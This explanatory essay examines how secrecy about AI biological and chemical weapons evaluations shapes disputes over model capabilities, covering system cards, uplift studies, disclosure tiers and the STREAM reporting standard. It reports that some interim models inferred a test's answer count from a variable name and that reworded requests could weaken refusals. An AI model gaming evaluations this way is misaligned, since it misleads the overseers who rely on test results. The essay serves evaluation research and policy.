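# How secrecy about hazardous AI evaluations affects disputes over what the models can do

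## What the tests produce and why parts are withheld

Companies that build large AI models, and some government agencies, test whether those models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Specialists call these tests dangerous capability evaluations. The developer usually summarises the results in a model report (many companies say "system card"), a public document on safety testing released with a new model. The summary omits a good deal, which may include the test questions, the model's answers and the marking scheme, sometimes because they could help an attacker and sometimes for more ordinary reasons. Outside experts then argue about what the model can do without having seen the evidence the company relied on.

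OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the model's results on 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover the stages of making a biological weapon and focus on know-how that people normally gain only by doing the work or by knowing someone who has. Neither organization has published the questions. OpenAI calculated an expert baseline of 80% from the most common expert answer to each question, and it uses that figure as a warning line. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those responses as successes, the score rose to 90%.

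Suppose two virologists read these scores, which differ by 16 questions. One assumes that Astra could have answered most of the 16, since OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests whether or not they could fulfil them, and she concludes that the model beats experts on weapons know-how. Her colleague suspects that the refused questions were also the hardest, and he concludes that the model probably doesn't beat experts. Dropping the refusals from the count, as the nonprofit testing group SecureBio does to correct its scores, would give roughly 86%. The virologists would want to see the 16 questions and Astra's responses to decide between these readings, but neither can get them. OpenAI also thinks the test may be saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the ceiling for the test to distinguish between them, and it may retire the set.

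### Three kinds of test

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, names three kinds of biological test: benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and uplift studies. It sorts test details into three tiers of disclosure.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed marking scheme. It is easy to repeat and produces a score that analysts can compare across models, but the score needs careful interpretation. SecureBio (2026) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on four question benchmarks and reported that it outscored the human specialists on all of them. However, the specialists had often answered only some of the questions, and on one benchmark the only person who beat the model had answered two.

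In expert red-teaming, specialists talk freely with the model and try to get dangerous help from it. This produces transcripts and a professional judgment, both of which depend on who does the testing, because different specialists ask different questions. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours testing GPT-5.5 this way. They judged that the model generally kept its answers on risky subjects at a high level, but that a change of wording could weaken its refusals.

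An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and without it. In 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory tasks. Some of the novices could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what governments care about, which is whether a model makes a person more able to do harm. They are also slow, so the models tested may be out of date before researchers finish the analysis.

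Developers tend to combine all three kinds of test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, has sections on expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and several automated tests, and the company draws on all of them for its overall finding on biological risk.

### The layers of evidence

Each test produces several kinds of evidence, and a developer can publish some and withhold others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for model reports, divides benchmark reporting in a similar way. The table below adds transcripts, which matter most for red-teaming and uplift studies.

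| Layer | If it is missing, an outsider can still check | But cannot check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model: who might cause harm, by what route, and where AI would help | Whether the developer ran the test competently | Whether the test bears on any real danger |
| Task items: the questions or exercises | The trend from one model to the next | How hard the items are, and whether the answer key is right |
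| Model version and elicitation: the prompting, tools and training that bring out full ability | How the reported scores compare with a baseline | Whether a better-equipped user would get more out of the model |
| Transcripts: the full record of what the model and its users wrote | The overall success rate | Why the model failed, refused or succeeded |
| Scoring rules | The developer's arithmetic | Whether another reasonable rule would change the result |
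| Scores, with human baselines | The design of the test | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |
| Interpretation: the argument from scores to risk | The results themselves | What evidence would have changed the developer's mind |

A change of scoring rule has altered a published finding. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three model reports from spring 2025. OpenAI had given o1 and o3 a virology test in which each question had one correct choice, and both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran both models under its stricter rule, which gives credit only for finding every correct choice. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden the improvement.

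In the same paper, Reed and colleagues give an example of missing task items. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning, or whether a vague answer could earn a mark. Even a carefully measured score on such a test is hard to connect to any particular danger.

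Which version of a model was tested can matter more than anything else in the report. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers two versions of an OpenAI model, the one intended for launch and a "railfree" one that lacks the trained tendency to refuse. On a task about defeating the safety checks that sellers of synthetic DNA apply to orders, the launch version refused outright, while the railfree version set a record. Someone told only that "GPT-5.6 Sol" took the test could come away with either result.

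Elicitation raises a similar but less visible problem. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed, based on the public evidence. The reviewers nonetheless estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources. They suspected that a larger computing budget would have raised the model's score, but they could not check.

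Transcripts can reveal faults in a test that don't show up in the scores. OpenAI retired one protein-design test partly because of a fault its staff found in the transcripts. Models were supposed to work without knowing how many of five candidates were correct, but some interim versions of the model inferred from a variable name in the test software that exactly one was.

The reanalysis of the Active Site study is a stronger case, because the records changed the explanation of a public result. The study had found no significant difference in overall success between novices with AI and novices without. Some readers took this as proof that hands-on skill is a real barrier, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were too weak. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND went through the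 participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied list, which needed only a computer. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step, but only 12 of them completed the task, so the laboratory work looked like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked.

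That puts the success rate at the hands-on stage as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% implied by the original coding. Bad advice from the models therefore accounts for some of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledged that the reanalysis does not show how the people who chose wrongly would have done at the hands-on stage.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

Developers who withhold test records often appeal to the idea of an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and harms someone or enables someone to do harm. His everyday example is a burglar who learns where a family keeps its money and when it will be home. The definition covers only true information, but a transcript from a weapons test may mix sound instructions with errors, and a reader without training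 may be unable to tell them apart. With the answer key, that reader could, so the key could be more dangerous than the transcript.

An attention hazard is the risk of drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Bostrom argued that an adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, so anyone who singles out the best ones shortens the search. Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. He cites *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

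The fact that information is already on the internet does not fully justify publishing it. Conspicuous secrecy is also risky, because a blacked-out passage shows readers where valuable information may be.

### Four reasons for withholding

Hazard is one of several reasons for keeping a test private, and public discussion often confuses them. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes a case that involved two of these reasons. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its chatbot, recounted a conversation in which the chatbot laid out an attack with a modified pathogen. He asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen for fear of inspiring someone, and he declined to name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

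When evaluators withhold material because it is hazardous, they can remove the dangerous details and publish the rest. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that a report on a benchmark include one example question, with details such as the name of a virus removed. If the material is hazardous throughout, a vetted reviewer can read it and report a conclusion. Some details are hazardous only for a time. OpenAI withheld the names of software products in which Astra had found security flaws, since attackers could exploit those flaws until the makers fixed them.

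Legal classification differs in that the developer cannot waive it. The law restricts classified information to people with a government clearance and a need to know. In May 2026 a notice from NIST, the US standards agency, titled *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, announced that the government's AI testing centre had made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. If results from such a test are classified, an outside reviewer, however good their judgment, cannot see them without a clearance unless the government declassifies them.

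A third reason for withholding tests, unrelated to danger, is contamination. Developers train models on enormous quantities of internet text, and a model can score well from memory if that text includes a test's questions and answers. OpenAI saw signs of this on a cybersecurity test built from known software flaws, where Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published one, and used that to get in. The remedy is to publish a sample, withhold the rest, and release the whole set once nobody uses it. The benefit OpenAI names for the 60 Gryphon questions is that they are uncontaminated because they are unpublished. If the company retires the questions, that reason will no longer apply. It may still have good grounds for secrecy, given their subject, but it would have to justify that secrecy by the hazard of publishing them.

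The last reason for withholding is commercial confidentiality, which covers contracts with testers, privately owned test sets and a company's training methods. The word "hazard" can make this hard to tell apart from public safety. Bostrom's catalogue, for example, includes "intellectual property hazard", where the harm is that a rival firm gains an advantage. The Frontier Model Forum lists misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards together as grounds for keeping certain training data private, without saying how much each one matters. A non-disclosure agreement, a waiver or a legal duty to disclose addresses the commercial concern, but redacting virus names does not.

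All four reasons can apply to a single document. Unless a developer states which reason applies to which passage, outsiders cannot tell whether to ask for a redacted copy, a cleared reviewer, a sample question or a change to a contract.

### Reproducing, auditing and interpreting

People who call for "verification" of a test may want its result reproduced, audited or interpreted. Reproducing it means running the test again and getting much the same number, which requires the items, the scoring rules and access to the same model in the same set-up. Auditing it means checking the records of the original test to confirm that the testers did what they reported and that their conclusion follows. Interpreting it means deciding what the number implies about real-world danger.

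Outsiders can reproduce a result on a private model if the developer gives them access. On SecureBio's virology test, OpenAI scored Astra at 56%, or about 60% excluding refusals. SecureBio ran the test on a pre-release version and got 58% excluding refusals. This agreement gives outsiders some reason to trust the figure. Public documents alone are unlikely to allow such checks often. McCaslin and colleagues warned that even a highly detailed report may not permit replication, because the model version, the test or the supporting software may be private.

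An audit does not require a second run. The Active Site reanalysis was largely an audit, and *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* proposes another, in which a third party would see all of Anthropic's unpublished data, question the company and publish a conclusion.

Neither procedure guarantees that experts will agree on what the results mean. The New York Times obtained more than a dozen conversations from scientists who had tested chatbots, and showed them to seven specialists. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could ever assemble a virus, and worried about experienced people instead. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought that a biologist could easily adapt to people a toxin recipe that a chatbot had designed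 for use on rodents. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic, whose model had produced the recipe, answered that plausible-sounding text is a long way from what someone would need in order to act. The experts disagree about the threat model, in particular how much practical skill the attacker already has and how much that skill matters. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, while Palacios's argument assumes the opposite. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* concedes that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk is still unknown.

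Releasing documents would therefore not be enough to resolve such a dispute publicly. The two sides would first have to agree on the claim they are disputing, including the kind of attacker, the task and the amount of help, and say beforehand what result would count against them. Somebody would have to reproduce or audit the result, and people who trust neither side would need to see the material or have good reason to rely on those who had. The reasoning that leads from the result to a conclusion about risk would have to be written down so that critics could challenge it. Developers could publish much of this without revealing dangerous details, but Reed and colleagues found no concrete conditions in any of the three reports under which the developer would have withdrawn its conclusion.

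## The case for withholding details

To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers have to work out which steps are difficult, write questions about those steps and establish the right answers. An attacker would have to do much of the same work, but can skip it if the testers publish everything.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the groundwork for a test of AI models on bacterial weapons. Ten biosecurity specialists helped break an attack down into nine categories of activity, 27 smaller elements and 117 tasks. They marked tasks as essential or merely helpful, and estimated how far an AI model could assist with each. The researchers published a few sample tasks and all the categories and elements, which they thought added nothing substantial to the existing literature.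 They restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could give an attacker a step-by-step "blueprint".

The team then collected 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask and cut them to 1,361, partly by discarding those easily answered without AI. For the next stage, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, gathered more than 7,000 candidate items and kept 1,010, after removing duplicates, poor items and items that would not reveal uplift. This filtering improves the test, since testers learn little about AI from a question that a search engine can answer. It also makes the finished set more useful to an attacker, because it lists things worth asking a model.

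Results broken down by step and by model would also help a malicious user see where people get stuck and which model to ask for help. Even a finding published without details can help. Bostrom pointed out that demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to succeed in repeating it.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the US government's AI safety institute, advised against publishing detailed results from red-teaming biological AI models, which work with material such as gene and protein sequences. The centre wanted to avoid spreading "misuse roadmaps" and thought that anyone who knew a test in full could find ways around it. It recommended publishing part of the information and giving some outside experts secure access to the rest. Its worry applies only partly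 to chatbots because, in the centre's view, they mainly put existing knowledge within reach of more people, while a biological model could produce a dangerous design that nobody had before.

### Harmless pieces, hazardous together

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a fact that might help an attacker to one piece of a puzzle. Any one piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown. The hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous, because having it saves the attacker the most work.

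Suppose a project has four independent steps, and an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 5% chance of completing the last. His overall chance is about 3.6%. Perfect information about the three easy steps would raise it only to 5%, while information that raised his chance on the hard step to 50% would raise his overall chance to about 36%. Graded answers to questions about the hard step could therefore help the attacker more than any number of answers about the others, though they may not help much if that step depends on laboratory skill.

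Pieces of information that seem harmless separately can also be hazardous together. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails three-quarters of the questions in a test, but whose correct answers amount to fairly complete instructions for one task. Published questions and answers could likewise add up to a method, even if an editor cleared each item separately and blacked out the name of a virus here and there. The editor would also have to consider what other developers had already released, since an attacker can read all of it.

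### Publication is permanent

A developer can withhold a document now and release it later, but it can't undo a release. Late attempts at secrecy can backfire, as the British government's attempt to suppress *Spycatcher* did. Lewis and colleagues warn that even public concern can draw people's interest to a weapon. They cite accounts that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme, and that Japan took the international rejection of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought them useful.

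The hazard can also grow after publication. Lewis and colleagues give the example of information that relies on a technique about to become much cheaper. With AI, a later model might also supply the pieces that today's readers lack. Someone deciding whether to publish a transcript therefore has to guess how useful it will be to an attacker in several years, and can't undo publication if the guess is wrong. Lewis and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it.

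They also describe a case in which withholding details backfired. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that, they said, existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal accepted this because no effective antitoxin was known. Withholding the sequence severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. It also made it harder to discover that the researchers' claim was wrong, which emerged when other laboratories obtained strains of the bacterium and found that an existing antitoxin worked.

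Lewis and colleagues do not take this as an argument for publishing everything. They judged that the toxin could at worst become a new terror weapon that would be hard to use on a large scale, so the benefits of at least limited disclosure may have outweighed the risks. They were more wary about a 2001 paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so disclosure might need a stronger justification. By the same reasoning, a developer has a stronger case for withholding test details about pandemic viruses than about poisons.

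Some biosecurity researchers want to restrict very little information. SecureBio's *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how well models refuse dangerous biology questions without refusing harmless ones, aims to isolate "the tiny fraction of information" that could lead to catastrophe. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), on training data for biological models, likewise asks policymakers to leave the vast majority of that data easily accessible. Neither is about reporting test results, but the same principle would restrict an answer key on pandemic viruses and not the number of questions or the scoring rule. Some cases will be harder to decide. Lewis and colleagues argued that biology has no "bright lines" between information that is useful only for harm and information that is safe to share.

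### Is it already public?

One objection to withholding details is that attackers can find most of this material in a library. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reports sceptics' claim that anything a terrorist does with a language model could eventually be done with Google Scholar. Some test questions come from open sources. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the makers of one question set inserted errors into public laboratory protocols, whose correct versions an attacker could look up. Ackerman and colleagues also accept that considerable information about biological weapons is on the open web, and that a model that only repeats it is unlikely to change what attackers can do.

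The usual reply is that somebody still has to find the right public documents, reject the wrong ones and fit the rest together. The LessWrong post suggests thinking of capability as the effort a task takes, instead of something a person either has or lacks. Ackerman and colleagues count it as uplift if a model finds or combines public information far faster than a person with a search engine could. A published test could save an attacker the same work.

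How much it helps to withhold public facts depends on the attacker. Lewis and colleagues reasoned that defenders can share easily discovered facts widely when the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, since those adversaries probably know them already. They also reasoned that if there are many unsophisticated adversaries, most of them may be unable to discover even an easy fact on their own. Withholding public facts from a state weapons programme therefore achieves little, and the reply about selection and assembly applies mainly to amateurs.

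The best evidence for withholding details is indirect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use both AI models and the internet, while others had only the internet. The internet-only group got about 5% right and the AI group more than 17%, so being able to search the open web did not give novices most of the answers.

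On one of the eight sets, a virology design problem, the AI group had no advantage. It scored 53% and the internet group scored 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was the only problem for which the researchers gave both groups the key published paper. They suggest that participants therefore only had to read the paper, not search the literature for it. If so, much of the difficulty lay in knowing which paper to read, and a published test that pointed to the right sources would remove that difficulty.

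That is only a hypothesis, though. Nobody attempted the same problem without the paper, so the study can't show how much the paper helped. The models did not receive the paper and sometimes refused to answer, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

A more direct experiment would give one group of novices a weapons test with its answer key and another group a search engine, but few researchers are likely to try it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people who run or publish studies of AI help with weapons development risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so they often use harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The danger of the subject therefore partly explains the lack of direct evidence that test details would help an attacker. That lack shouldn't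 reassure anyone very much, but it doesn't show that the details would help either.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a scheme for deciding who should see what information, based on discussions among its member companies and outside experts. Under the scheme, evaluators should share something more widely only when they have high confidence that this will not create an information or attention hazard. The table lists every item in the scheme. The tier for items in the right-hand column may change with the test result.

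| Tier | Placed here in general | Placed here, but may move with the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; participant profile; study limitations | Models tested; task examples; analysis methodology; key high-level findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | In-depth evaluation methods | Fully specified threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation; high-level account of model enhancements |
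| 3. Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

The trusted networks may include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers and third-party facilitators. Even they should not see everything, and if a threat is very large, the Forum would keep the full threat model mostly private.

The Forum reserves the private tier for people who need the information to act, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security agencies. A specific vulnerability, meaning a known way to get hazardous output from a particular model, belongs there at first. The evaluator may share it more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The evaluator can tell the trusted networks straight away that some model is exploitable, without naming the model or the method.

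The public would therefore learn the score, the human baseline and the study's limitations, but not the complete threat model or the detailed reasoning from score to risk. The specialists consulted by The New York Times disagreed about those last two parts. The scheme may well keep hazardous material from attackers, but it would also prevent most people in the dispute from seeing much of the material they disagree about.

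The Forum is particularly cautious about uplift studies and says their detailed methods should stay within trusted networks or remain private. Zhang and colleagues were more open, publishing their study's design, cohort sizes and scores for each set of problems. They acknowledged that the paper was a potential attention hazard because it publicizes the finding that novices with AI can match experts. They left out operational detail, but argued that concealing the finding would hold back better safeguards.

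Experts disagreed over whether to publish details of elicitation, which the Forum calls "model enhancement". The scheme puts these details in the trusted tier, but according to a footnote, many experts wanted them public and there was not enough consensus to move them. Supporters of publication can argue that a score means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried. The argument for secrecy is that attackers can use the same methods to bring out a model's full ability. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent, or general principles such as whether the model could use tools. This information would partly answer the doubts outside reviewers had about the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1.

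Zhang and colleagues' results offer little support for secrecy about elicitation. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the novices left much of the models' ability unused. On a molecular biology set, the models alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. But the models reached 49% with plain prompts and no worked examples, so the novices didn't score lower for want of an elaborate method. They might have done better by relying on the model more.

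### When the result decides what is disclosed

For the items in the right-hand column, the Forum recommends less disclosure when the result is worrying. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. If the test reveals a serious weakness in a model, the report should not name the model unless it is already publicly available.

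The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more than usual when they make an "inability safety claim", a claim that the model lacks a certain capability. One reason is that outsiders need the details to check the claim, since people may rely on it when deciding that a model is safe to release. Another is that a record of a model failing contains less information that could be used to cause harm. But an answer key is just as hazardous when the model scores badly, so an inability claim is a good reason to publish details of the elicitation effort and perhaps some failed transcripts, but not the key.

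Taken one document at a time, these rules are sensible. The trouble is that outsiders can also learn from the pattern of disclosure. Suppose that 20% of models have some dangerous capability, and that developers withhold the details for 80% of the models that have it and for 10% of those that don't. Out of 100 models, the numbers are:

| | Details withheld | Details published | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
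| Has the capability | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Lacks the capability | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Suppose 20 of 100 models have a hazardous capability, and developers withhold evaluation details for 16 of those 20 and for 8 of the other 80. Before any report comes out, an outsider should give each model a 20% chance of having the capability. That chance rises to 16 in 24, or about 67%, if the developer withholds the details, and falls to 4 in 76, or about 5%, if the developer publishes them. Withholding therefore gives an attacker a good idea of which models to try, even though nobody has disclosed a hazardous fact. Outside experts can make the same guess, but they lack the evidence to check it. The eight harmless models also come under suspicion, although their developers withheld details for other reasons, such as a contract with a tester.

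How much withholding reveals depends on how often developers withhold details about harmless models. If they did so for 40% of harmless models instead of 10%, withholding would raise the probability that a model is hazardous only to 33%. If they never did so, withholding would show that the model is hazardous. Heeding the call for fuller disclosure of inability claims would move developers closer to never withholding details about harmless models, so withholding would reveal more.

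If a developer announces the risk level anyway, its silence about the details reveals little more. The Forum thinks that even a high-level finding may be too sensitive to publish if, for example, it confirms a specific new biological threat. What silence reveals matters most in such cases.

British public bodies have a similar problem with freedom-of-information requests. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from the regulator, the ICO, allows a body to refuse to say whether it holds something if either answer would be revealing. In one case the Greater London Authority would not say whether the Mayor of London had an official car, because the answer could help someone planning to harm him. Under the guidance, bodies that deal with certain sensitive information should use this response consistently, and may use it even when they hold nothing, because refusing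 only when they held the information would confirm that they had it.

A developer can apply the same idea by deciding before a test what it will publish and keeping to that whatever the result. It might always publish the scores, human baselines, hours of elicitation and overall risk level, never publish the answer key, and release vulnerabilities after 12 months. In the example, if developers withheld details for 80% of all models regardless of capability, they would withhold them for 16 capable models and 64 harmless ones. Each of those 80 models would still have a 20% chance of being capable, so outsiders could not infer anything about a model's capability from the fact that details were withheld.

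A fixed rule about what to publish has to be safe even for the worst result, so a developer will sometimes withhold details it could have safely published about a harmless model. The rule also prevents the developer from publishing extra evidence only when it claims that a model lacks a hazardous capability. The developer could instead give that evidence to outside reviewers after every test, whatever the result. It would also have to publish the rule before the test, because outsiders otherwise couldn't tell a standing policy from a decision made after seeing the score.

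## The case for publishing details

When a developer reports how far its model could help with a biological weapon, people outside the company have to decide how to respond. Legislators, for example, may use the finding to decide whether to restrict a whole class of models. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and other outsiders need to see the evidence itself to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. They want developers to work as scientists do, by stating what result would prove them wrong and giving enough detail for others to check their findings.

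Developers also have a stake in the results because, as Epoch AI pointed out, a company can avoid delays and extra safeguards by testing its model lightly or reporting less than it found. McCaslin and colleagues list companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. They don't accuse AI developers of fraud, but developers can also mislead readers through honest mistakes, which are more likely because several teams often run the tests under intense time pressure.

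Secrecy about an evaluation can hide flaws in the test as well as dangerous information. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA that gets past the safety checks sellers apply to orders and still works as intended. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model met all five marking criteria for only one of ten pathogens, well short of the level the company would call even a "low concern". Anthropic also disclosed that the automatic marking might reject designs that would work and accept ones that wouldn't, and that it planned to drop the test. Without that disclosure, readers would probably have found the result reassuring. Knowing about the flaw doesn't help anyone make a weapon, but it gives readers a reason to rely less on the result.

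### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

In June 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI examined what eight developers had published about biological risk. They found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had released any information on whether they tested for it. The other four, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, differed a good deal in what they published. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini.

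Ho and Berg could interpret the benchmarks whose makers had published their methods and some sample questions. They judged SecureBio's virology test the most informative of the three in common use, because it asks about practical know-how that is hard to find in print. The questions in another, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, reminded them of a science quiz, perhaps because its makers designed it for research on making models forget hazardous knowledge. Models had already come close to the top score on that benchmark, which will alarm readers less if they have seen the questions and not just the benchmark's name.

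They could draw few conclusions from most of the other evaluations. They wrote that they could do little more than trust the results, even from the developers that had disclosed the most. They accepted that some omissions probably keep dangerous information from attackers, and that the right amount of disclosure depends on whether a test is meant to inform the public, the developer or policymakers. But they thought avoiding information hazards was unlikely to be "the full story", because the reports also left out details that seemed harmless and important. These included who had done the red-teaming, whether the elicitation was sufficient and, for Anthropic's trial measuring help with acquiring a weapon, the range of possible scores.

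The review can't show why developers left these details out. Some may have wanted to protect commercial methods, and others may not have thought to include them. Publishing details of elicitation is also disputed, since some experts believe they would help attackers, but it is much harder to justify keeping a range of possible scores secret.

Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The tests were not strong evidence that the model could help an amateur build a weapon, but they couldn't rule it out, which was enough to support a precaution. The missing details would have mattered more if Anthropic had used the same tests to argue for loosening its safeguards.

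### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard called STREAM, a checklist of what a model report should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark. They drafted it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
| --- | --- | --- |
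| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on; which scores would suggest that a capability is present or absent; an example question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions; how experts made and checked the answer key; who or what did the marking, and how reliably |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version; the safeguards switched on; the prompts, tools and computing budget |
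| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; margins of uncertainty; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and what help they had, or else why there were none and what to compare the model with instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have overturned it; expected progress; the time staff had to consider the results; any notable disagreements |

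A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. The points measure only how well the developer has reported its tests, so a report could earn full marks for a badly designed test if it gave readers enough information to see that the design was bad.

The most demanding criterion concerns what would overturn the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical developer that tells British and American government testers, before the evaluation, that it would move its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions held. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. If the model then met two of the five, outsiders would know that it had come close, and the developer could not raise the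 threshold afterwards without their noticing. A developer can publish such a rule without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

Most of the 28 criteria require harmless facts of this kind. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts and people familiar with the companies' testing, and changed or dropped criteria that these advisers considered sensitive. If a detail is still too dangerous to publish, the developer can meet the criterion by having an independent reviewer vouch for it.

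### Three model reports from 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because the reports were among the most detailed available. For most of the tests, two analysts worked separately before the group settled on a judgment, and the companies had a chance to object.

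Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, since either people or a model may do the marking, and a test may or may not have a human baseline. Reed and colleagues counted 23 in all, apparently by merging the alternatives. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly by at least one report for at least one test, and eight of those 16 were met fully by some report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and saying what evidence would have falsified the conclusion.

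These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so they overstate how well each report did on its own. For any one test, Google's report at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and Anthropic's met no more than 11 of 23.

The developers could have filled some of the gaps by copying each other. On the virology test, Google gave margins of uncertainty but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers to Google's chart. The model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test, who had taken a harder version. Even so, adding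 the published scores made the chart evidence that the model performed at a roughly expert level, not just that it had steadily improved.

Hazard alone also doesn't easily explain the missing example questions. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* recommended publishing one question per benchmark, redacted where necessary. The three reports came out between April and June. OpenAI had already published a partly redacted question in a 2024 study, so it knew how. Developers may also have worried about contamination, but Reed and colleagues observe that publishing one question damages a test far less than publishing all of them.

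Other assessments from that year look more favourable because their criteria are less demanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a catalogue of developers' testing, credits an Anthropic system card with reporting its test environment, elicitation, baselines and thresholds. A report can mention all of these and still omit what a critic needs to judge whether the elicitation was good enough.

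### How the answer format changed a result

SecureBio's virology test is the clearest case of a harmless detail changing a conclusion. When each question had one correct answer, o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When models had to pick all the correct answers and no others, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An outsider who knew only the first result could reasonably have told a government that the new generation of models was no better at practical virology.

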